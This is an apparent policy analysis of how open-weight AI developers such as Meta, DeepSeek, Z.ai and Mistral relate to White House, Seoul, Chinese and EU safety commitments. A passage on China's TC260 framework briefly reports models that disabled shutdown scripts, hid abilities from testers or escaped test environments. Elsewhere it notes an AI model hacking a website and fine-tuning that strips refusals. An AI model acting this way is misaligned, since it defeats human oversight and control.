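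OpenAI's proposed limit raises a different difficulty because regulators might want to lower it after a bad surprise. A developer can measure a model against the current limit before publishing it and hold it back if it is too capable. If the limit only ever rises, a model that was below it at release will stay below it unless modifiers or better tools make the model more capable. But if regulators lowered the limit, a closed developer could restrict or withdraw a model that no longer qualified, while published weights would remain in use above the new limit.

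Amodei bases his proposals on the view that misuse "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". That fairly describes a closed service, but with open weights misuse also depends on whether the people running the model leave the safeguards alone. Amodei's position on liability fits open weights better. He argues, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. A court could apply that standard to the decision to publish, which the developer controlled, without asking the developer to recall anything.

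### Signing in good faith

A defender of the open-weight signatories could fairly object that they did not promise the impossible, because the drafters wrote the commitments to accommodate them. The wording supports this. The White House text covers only unreleased weights and opens with the statement that "different AI actors have different responsibilities". The Paris shutdown clause applies only as far as the developer's control extends, and the next clause mentions the benefits of open-weight development. Developers in Paris agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with their existing arrangements. Ee and O'Brien attribute the silence of the 2023 commitments on publishing weights to disagreement among the signatories, which suggests that everyone involved knew about the problem.

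On the question of honesty the objection succeeds. A company that signed the 2023 commitments or the Paris Call and went on publishing weights has not broken its word by doing so. The case is weaker for the Accord, which covers monitoring during deployment and the prevention of unintended hacking, and whose signatories include Meta and Nvidia. Both could reply that "deployment" means their own services. No one is in a position to rule on that reply, since the Accord creates no regulatory requirements and the president told reporters that it was morally binding. (The EU's code is different in this respect, because it has a regulator behind it.)

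The loose wording helps closed developers as well. "Where appropriate" lets any company decline an outside evaluation, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reports. But the limits written in for open weights also mean that the same signature commits different companies to very different things. Anthropic and Mistral both promised in Paris to be able to shut down the operations they control. That covers nearly all use of Anthropic's models, but it leaves out every copy of Mistral's models that a customer, a rival or a criminal has already downloaded.

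## How has Meta acted inside the industry's safety bodies?

Meta made the White House commitments in July 2023, joined the Frontier Model Forum and made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and kept publishing the weights of its Llama models. After April 2025 it released no new open language model until August 2026. Its record is a useful case for studying whether joining these bodies changes what an open-weight developer releases.

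### Joining while publishing Llama

Meta was one of the first seven companies to make the White House commitments, three days after it published the weights of Llama 2. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, quotes the version those seven signed, which covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so the promises about particular models did not apply to it. The September 2023 wording, which compares a model with its own developer's previous best, would cover each new top Llama model.

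Meta and Amazon joined the Frontier Model Forum ten months after its four founders launched it. The founders wanted members that develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint work. None of these criteria requires a company to keep its weights private. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities, partly to help members keep their voluntary commitments. It also gives members a way to share information about risks.

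Meta could contribute methods for testing models before release, analyses of how attackers might use a model, and examples of attacks on its own assistant. But it had no logs of how people misused downloaded copies of Llama, and if another member shared a better filter, Meta could install it only on its own service.

Meta claimed that it had kept its White House promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this, because they counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Their rule seems right for the most dangerous findings. If a company discovers a way to get weapons advice out of several firms' models, it needs to warn the other firms without making the method public.

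Meta released its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the safety framework it owed under the Seoul commitments. Meta would stop developing a model if its risk was critical, would not release it if the risk was high, and could release it if the risk was moderate or below. The main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, according to the change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 framework in 2026.

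That condition was narrow, because a model could give an attacker serious help without being essential to the attack. The 2025 framework also defined frontier AI as models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this definition let a company behind the leaders publish weights without applying the framework.

### How Meta scored on the White House commitments

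Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight White House promises. They broke the promises down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

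Meta scored 66.7%, level with Amazon and behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The mean was 53.3%.

Meta scored zero on weight security, as did ten other companies, including Nvidia. The three highest scorers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, each met only two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% is consistent with its individual scores.

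A zero means the scorers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep some security details secret. Theft also mattered less for Meta's main models of 2024 than for a closed developer's, since Meta was going to publish the weights anyway. Now that Meta keeps some of its strongest models closed, the same lack of public evidence would be more worrying. In its 2026 framework, Meta promises to include an overview of its weight security in the report on each frontier release.

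Meta's score implies that it missed ten indicators, and the published results are enough to identify seven of them. Three concern weight security. The others are sharing information with government, testing for every danger named in the commitments, giving trust and safety teams enough authority or resources, and helping citizens understand AI, which no company managed. Meta could have met all seven while continuing to publish weights.

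### Zuckerberg's case for openness

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open source on both commercial and safety grounds. He wrote that AI development was so competitive that publishing one model would not give away "a massive advantage" over the next best. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* also quotes his safety argument that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check.

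A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* treats this wording as a significant change, because Zuckerberg had long presented open models as what set Meta apart. The new statement is hard to reconcile with his earlier one, because if people are safer when everyone has similar models, holding back the strongest ones makes them less safe. Zuckerberg would need to explain at what level of capability his earlier argument stops applying.

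In August 2026 Zuckerberg returned to the earlier position in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. As evidence that open models help defenders, he cites Hugging Face's response to a security incident. According to Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), an OpenAI model had hacked the site, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

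That case is good evidence that restrictions on closed models can hinder defenders. The general argument is strongest for hacking, where defenders can use computing power to find and repair flaws. It is weaker for biological weapons, since extra computing power does not by itself get people vaccinated. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, and proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. He also says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy", but for open weights the adjustment could apply only to later models.

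### What Meta published and what it kept

In April 2025 Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. It only previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). A year later Meta's new superintelligence team launched Muse Spark as a closed model. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis notes that on most benchmarks Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese open-weight models from around the same time.

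Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer. It trained Glimmer on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Before doing so, it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish those weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

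The promised model, Muse Spark Open, arrived in October with 816 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company wants everyone to have access to the best models. But Meta had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance as the reasons.

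| Model | Date | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Published | *The Llama 4 Herd* |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Previewed April 2025 | Not published with the others | *The Llama 4 Herd* |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | SemiAnalysis |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Published | SiliconANGLE |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | By 2 September 2026 | Meta would not say | Constantin |
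| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Published | Meta |
| Muse Wonder | By 21 October 2026 | Closed | Kitson |

### Open release under the 2026 framework

Meta published version 2 of its framework on 7 April 2026, under the new name *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version widened the main test from models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to those that would "substantially contribute" to one, and added loss of control to the dangers it covers. It also softened the measures for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for critical-risk models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The wider test should put more models in the upper risk levels, but Meta can still go ahead with a model at those levels if it shows that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.

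When Meta announced version 2, it said the standards apply to open, API and closed deployments. The tests differ by type of release. For a closed service, Meta assumes that an attacker can send the model any prompt, including sophisticated jailbreaks. For open weights, it assumes that the attacker can also fine-tune the model. Before publishing weights, Meta therefore fine-tunes the model in the dangerous field to estimate the most an attacker could get it to do.

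The hacking test begins with simple challenges. A model that solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, given ten attempts at each, counts as moderate risk or lower. If it solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and does not deploy it until it has been tested on harder, more realistic attacks. For an open release, Meta also runs these tests on fine-tuned versions of the model.

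If Meta applies the fine-tuning rule strictly, it should rarely publish the weights of a high-risk model. For biology, its example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and 40% of the time under attack. Fine-tuning could remove those refusals. The framework's other safeguards against hacking, such as rate limits and identity checks, work only when the model is offered as a service.

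Meta promises to monitor whether its safeguards work after release and to watch for malicious hacking "across our products". It collects incident reports from outside the company, and will update a model's safety report after a major incident or when a closed model becomes open. The framework does not separately require Meta to look for misuse of downloaded weights, and it lists better monitoring after deployment as future research. Meta may also see less on its own services, because the August essay promises a private mode that hides users' information even from Meta.

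By October Meta was using the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so some of these rules may have changed. Meta says Muse Spark Open met the framework's thresholds for release and received extra safety training because its weights would be public. Meta published detailed test results in the model card on release day but said the full evaluation report would follow "soon", by which time outside criticism could only affect later releases.

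### The Accord and the Paris Call

Meta published Muse Spark Open sixteen days after signing the White House Accord. The Accord calls for a board committee, and Meta had already announced a similar arrangement. In the August essay, Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This could be a real check on an open release because it comes before the weights are public. But Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, and a controlling shareholder can usually replace directors who object.

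Meta's open models may face weaker outside checks than its closed ones. In August the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources cited by Geo News. Zuckerberg has proposed that laboratories give the government intermediate versions of new models during training, so that officials could look for dangers and strengthen important systems early. This would partly fill the gap, because open-weight developers can do it as easily as developers of closed models.

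Meta did not sign the Paris Call in November 2026, and it had refused to sign the EU's code of practice the year before. The Paris Call's shutdown clause was probably not the reason, since Mistral accepted it and still publishes weights.

### Did membership or competition hold Meta back?

Membership changed Meta's procedures. The Seoul commitments gave it a deadline for a public framework, which it met, and it later cited the framework when it released Muse Spark Open. On the White House commitments, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored an average of 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%, but this gap does not show that joining the Forum made members more careful. They are large AI companies with plenty of staff to write public documents, and Meta had belonged for only seven months when the scorers stopped collecting evidence.

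An effect on what Meta released is harder to find. Its memberships stayed the same after May 2024, but its policy on weights changed twice. When Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, better open-weight models were already available from China, so publishing the weights would probably have added little risk unless the model was unusually strong in some dangerous field. This weakens one possible defense of the membership theory, that the same promises began to matter more as Meta's models became more dangerous.

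Commercial motives explain the sequence more easily. In his essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", which is a reason to keep the newest model closed and publish an older one. Muse Spark Open was a version of 1.2 and came out after 1.3. Its licence has limited commercial terms, although many developers can use it free. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presents the return to open weights as an attempt to revive a struggling strategy, and Geo News links it to businesses' worries about rising AI bills. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) also treats the October release as a change of direction.

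A cautious company might also publish older models first, after watching how people use them on its own service, so the order of Meta's releases does not show whether caution or competition drove them. Muse Wonder is the best candidate for a model that Meta kept closed for safety, but Wang cited performance as well as security. Competition probably decided when Meta published and which models it chose, while the pledges influenced how it tested them. Stronger evidence for the membership theory would be a model that Meta had a clear business reason to publish but held back because it failed the company's own tests.

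## What have Chinese open-weight developers committed to?

The leading Chinese open-weight developers have made different commitments. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a similar Chinese pledge but not the Seoul one. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was not among the original signatories of either. All four also operate under Chinese law, which regulates public AI services closely but applies much less to downloads of model weights.

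### The signing record

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and does not think the low turnout necessarily showed a lack of interest. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers joined in February 2025. They were MiniMax, which makes language models and character chatbots, and 01.AI, which specialises in open-source language models. Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic AI signed at the same time. Three of the twenty companies on the UK government's list, last expanded on 7 February 2025, are Chinese.

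Alibaba and Tencent have invested in both Zhipu and MiniMax, but investors are not bound by the commitments of the companies they back. The Seoul commitments therefore do not cover Alibaba's Qwen models.

Many more Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge. In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body run from the state think tank CAICT, published the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) with seventeen first signatories. (An English translation lists DeepSeek under the literal name "DeepQuest".)

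| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
| MiniMax | Signed February 2025 | Signed |
| 01.AI | Signed February 2025 | Signed |
| DeepSeek | No | Signed |
| Alibaba | No | Signed |
| Tencent | No | Signed |
| Moonshot AI | No | Not among the first signatories |
| Xiaomi | No | Not among the first signatories |

Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the statement, checked whether anyone at eight AI companies had signed. It found a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Meta or xAI. Zhang was the only corporate leader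 to sign. His signature is personal and does not limit what Z.ai may publish, but it shows that the head of a leading open-weight company was willing to endorse a stricter position than the heads of the closed companies.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

The pledge has six parts. Companies agree to set up safety teams under a named leader, test models before each release or update, protect data, secure the systems that run their AI, publish information about their models' abilities and limits, and do safety research. A developer can do nearly all of this whether or not it publishes weights.

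The first part includes a promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". This goes further on publishing weights than the White House commitments of 2023 did, but the signatories did not define "appropriate". A company could satisfy the clause by printing a warning on the download page or by withholding a dangerous model. In the Chinese wording of the 2025 version, companies take these measures when they open-source a model, which is the last point at which they can still act on every copy.

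The Chinese commitments resemble the Seoul ones on safety teams, red-teaming and transparency. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes them as closely mirroring the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese pledge has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are intolerable. Its signatories agreed only to set "realistic safety risk baselines", and the pledge states no consequence for a model that fails to meet them.

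Testing under the two pledges also focuses on different dangers. For large models, the Chinese text prioritizes general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, education, finance and law. A test of whether a medical chatbot gives reliable answers would fit this list. The text does not mention biological weapons or hacking by AI, which were prominent in the White House commitments, although companies also promise to research "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Signatories do not promise to protect weights from theft, although some of them also have closed models.

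### What followed the pledge

In July 2025, seven months after signing, DeepSeek and other large signatories disclosed through CAICT how they had carried out the commitments. A safety policy of the kind promised in Seoul is more useful than such disclosures for predicting release decisions, because it sets out in advance which test results would stop a release.

The same month, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), CAICT and several research institutions launched an expanded version of the pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which had high-level government backing and opened with a speech by Premier Li Qiang. It added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and left the clause on open source unchanged. It also strengthened the research commitment, so that companies would assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and prevent abuse in high-risk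 settings. This brought the pledge closer to the concerns of the Seoul signatories.

AI Frontiers pointed out that DeepSeek was absent from this second round, but that is weak evidence that the company was retreating. Research institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, had launched the new version, and CAICT described working with the signatory companies on disclosure and testing as the next step. DeepSeek had also just taken part in the disclosures under the original pledge.

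AI Frontiers' more serious criticism is that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them when its article was published. Each had committed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, a deadline that Meta met.

### Binding rules on services

*AI Policy in China*, a talk by Ng for Concordia AI, describes Chinese AI policy as layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The main binding rules for language models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023 and cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Providers must also keep banned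 content, such as calls to overthrow the state, out of the model's answers. When illegal content appears, they must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer that only uploads weights arguably falls within this exemption, because it does not run a service for users. The leading Chinese developers also run chat services in mainland China, and must comply with the Measures for those services. If another Chinese company builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights, that company takes on the duties of a provider. Someone who runs the same weights privately, or offers them only to customers outside mainland China, has no such duties under the Measures.

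The rules therefore give Chinese developers a strong reason to train models to avoid politically banned content, and the effects of that training are part of the weights. The rules give them much less reason to remove knowledge that would help someone abroad break into a computer network. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law did not change these incentives, since it created no new binding duties for AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

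In July 2026 Chinese officials met the country's AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which relied on a Reuters report. Because people abroad can download publicly posted weights, a licence rule could have required developers to get approval before publishing them. By late October China had new AI export controls, but Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* described them as "not the end of open weight". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few days later.

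Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* concludes that Chinese officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The government also has reasons to tolerate such releases. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that it supports open-weight development, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* connects open models with the spread of Chinese technical standards in developing countries. The Jamestown Foundation also thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models. Such a system could leave small models alone and review only the most capable ones before publication, but whether it restrained any developers would depend on the details.

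### What TC260 asks of open-source developers

TC260 is the national committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards. According to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), it released the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, after drafting it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties, but companies have good reason to read it as a sign of what the regulator may later require.

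TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) officially acknowledges weaknesses in both closed and open models. With closed models, the developer alone designs the safeguards, under rules that outsiders find hard to audit and users cannot adjust. With open models, users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and no one can repair every downloaded copy. Sheehan and Singer (2025) observed in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the previous version, from September 2025, already showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

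According to Tse and colleagues' summary, TC260 advises open-source developers to work more closely with open-source communities to strengthen the rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and settle who is responsible for preventing misuse. These are sensible requests, and developers can meet all of them without recalling a model. However, DeepSeek mostly publishes its weights under the MIT License, which contains no prohibited uses, so it would need a different licence or a separate use policy to define them. A site that distributes the weights could then cite those terms when it removes a harmful modified version.

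In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, describes a broader system around it that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Companies are supposed to build safety into every step from design to operation and retirement, but they don't control how downloaded copies are operated or retired.

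Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, acknowledges in the same report that China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. So the outside checks that TC260 recommends are not yet fully in place.

The new framework covers some of the same extreme risks as Western companies' safety policies. TC260 calls for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and warns that self-improving AI systems could develop beyond human control. It also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments. This differs considerably from the 2024 commitments, which emphasized reliability in hospitals, schools and banks.

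### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 provides the thresholds missing from the 2024 pledge. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote it as guidance for developers of the most capable models. No regulator enforces it, and a company can adopt all, part or none of it. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to the second version of TC260's framework.

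The framework has six stages, according to Tse and colleagues, whose own framework adapts it for open weights. A developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates the results against the thresholds, reduces the risks and oversees the whole process. Besides red lines, the original framework sets yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safety and security measures. The thresholds cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

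Many of the framework's procedures, including some responses to a yellow line, depend on the developer still controlling access to the model. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that open-weight developers should set lower capability thresholds for action than closed developers do.

The framework has gained some influence, though it has no legal force. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to the framework's red-line categories in the December 2026 policy on systemic risk. This is weaker than a promise to stop at a particular test score, but it gives outsiders something more definite to hold DeepSeek to than the "realistic" baselines of 2024.

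### The talks of September 2026

Seven of the ten most-used models on the platform OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures quoted in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026). President Xi visited Washington the following month, and Hall presented the spread of Chinese open models as a problem for him and the US president, because American proposals for AI safety tend to rely on developers keeping control of their models.

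The summit produced no known agreement on open weights. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government agreed to slow development. Xi called for joint efforts to prevent misuse and for keeping AI under human control, but China's foreign ministry had dismissed the American laboratories' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". President Trump had written before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

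The incident channel could be useful for open-weight models. If someone used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, American officials could quickly tell Beijing which model was involved and how the attacker had used it. The developer could then change its next release, and sites that distribute weights could remove dangerous modified versions.

The two governments may take more interest in the subject as models improve. An article in Lawfare, based partly on conversations with AI researchers in China, predicts that both will be unhappy once anyone in the world can download a powerful hacking tool, and suggests that this could be only months away. If so, limiting the hacking ability of published models would benefit both countries. Both would have to give something up, since American companies also publish weights.

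### Are Chinese developers outside the safety commitments?

Most of the leading Chinese developers have made at least one safety commitment. Three signed the same Seoul text as OpenAI and Google, and at least seventeen companies made the domestic pledge. They also have binding assessment and registration duties for their public services in China, whereas the joint pledges signed by American companies are voluntary. But those duties mainly concern content, so they are a poor substitute for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

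The claim fits Moonshot best, but it is misleading even for Moonshot. The company cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a more concrete measure against misuse than anything in the 2024 pledge. Z.ai, which has the longest record of signatures, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. A company's signatures are therefore an unreliable guide to how carefully it releases models. But a company that has promised nothing can drop its precautions for the next model without breaking a promise.

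The claim that Chinese commitments match Western ones was weak in 2024 and is stronger now. The clearest remaining difference is that the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments were late to publish their safety policies. Z.ai co-wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia AI in November 2026, about 21 months after the Seoul deadline. The framework offers guidance to developers in general, so it is debatable whether it counts as the policy Z.ai owed for its own models. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but its December 2026 summary is closer to what the signatories promised because it sets rules for DeepSeek's own releases.

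The gap between Chinese and Western thresholds has also narrowed. The 2024 pledge had none, but a Chinese developer can now adopt red lines from Framework 2.0. Western thresholds are not especially firm either, as Meta's revision of its framework in April 2026 showed. The most important threshold for an open-weight developer would be a test result at which it will not publish a model, and neither the Seoul commitments nor the Chinese ones specify one.

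Outside checks are harder to compare. The Seoul signatories agreed to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate", according to the UK government's text. Companies that signed the Chinese pledge accept the oversight of "all stakeholders", but the pledge doesn't give any particular evaluator access. In practice, Concordia AI runs a public platform that monitors the risks of leading models, and in August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. DeepSeek paid Concordia for a detailed assessment and let it publish unflattering results. But Concordia also helped write Framework 2.0, co-wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, and evaluates both DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models, so much of China's outside scrutiny depends on one small organisation.

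Once a model's weights are public, foreign governments can also test it without asking the developer for access. Lawfare reports that a joint American and British evaluation found Kimi K3 roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier. But tests run after release come too late to give the developer a reason to keep the weights private.

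## How did open-weight developers respond to the EU code?

Mistral, OpenAI and Amazon have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories. The AI Act, the law behind the code, applies to any of these companies that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it signed. Signing mainly changes how a company shows that it complies.

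### Duties under the AI Act

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. It can be based anywhere and need not charge for the model, according to a Commission question-and-answer page. A Chinese company that lets Europeans download its weights for free can therefore be a provider.

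Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk alongside the full text of the code, which Zacherl helped to draft. Under that definition, the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it must have a significant effect on the EU market.

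The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of the calculation. A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

The Act sets its threshold in computation, although a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), puts it at 70 billion weights. A model that uses 70 billion weights for every token would cross the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest version of Llama 3.1, nearly four times the threshold. An efficiently trained open-weight model can be very capable and still fall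 below the threshold, although the Commission can designate such a model individually.

The threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or let companies contest it quickly.

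### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. DeepSeek's MIT License appears to meet the licence condition, but Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open probably does not, because it limits commercial use.

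The exemption ends when a model has systemic risk. The case for exempting other models is that publication already provides much of the information that documentation would, since anyone can inspect the weights and test the model. That argument doesn't extend to a model that could help with a large cyberattack, because publishing its weights also gives attackers the model. The Act's preamble says that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open-source release, and that early notice to the Commission is therefore especially important when a developer plans to publish the weights. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it, which could be well before training ends.

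### What a company gains by signing

The Commission promised signatories "reduced burden and increased legal certainty" in a notice reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The legal news service MLex expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). A company that does not sign has to design its own way of meeting the Act's requirements and persuade the regulator that it is good enough.

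According to the code's opening section, adhering to the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its obligations. The main benefit of signing is that the company and the regulator work from the same checklist.

### The safety chapter and published weights

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The table sorts the chapter's main measures by whether they depend on control that the developer loses once it publishes the model's weights.

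| Measure | Needs control after release? | How it works for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers | No | Unchanged |
| Test dangerous capabilities | No | Testers must match the methods of likely attackers, which for open weights include fine-tuning |
| Use outside evaluators | No | Unchanged before release; afterwards, published weights can serve as their access |
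| Apply safeguards | Partly | Safeguards must suit the release method and withstand fine-tuning |
| Protect the weights from theft | No | The duty ends when the weights are public |
| Monitor the model after release | Yes | The developer can use feedback, public forums, code repositories and known malware |
| Report serious incidents | Partly | The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved |
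| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Yes | The code offers no substitute for copies already downloaded |

The drafters clearly had open weights in mind. The code's list of possible safeguards includes filtering the training data as well as filtering inputs and outputs. It also lists staged access, with the example of "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". (Parameters are the weights.)

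The code's most demanding measure for an open-weight developer is the safety margin. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable with room left for error. The margin must account for improvements in the model's abilities after testing and for the chance that someone will disable its safeguards. A company that publishes weights should assume that some users will remove the model's refusals, so applying this rule honestly would lead it to offer some models only as services.

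Monitoring is more of a compromise. A signatory must gather information about a model's effects once the model is on the market, and must also monitor any of its own products that run the model. It can look for misuse of copies elsewhere by searching malware and online forums. Under the code, this duty lasts until the provider stops making the model available, so it can end while thousands of downloaded copies are still in use.

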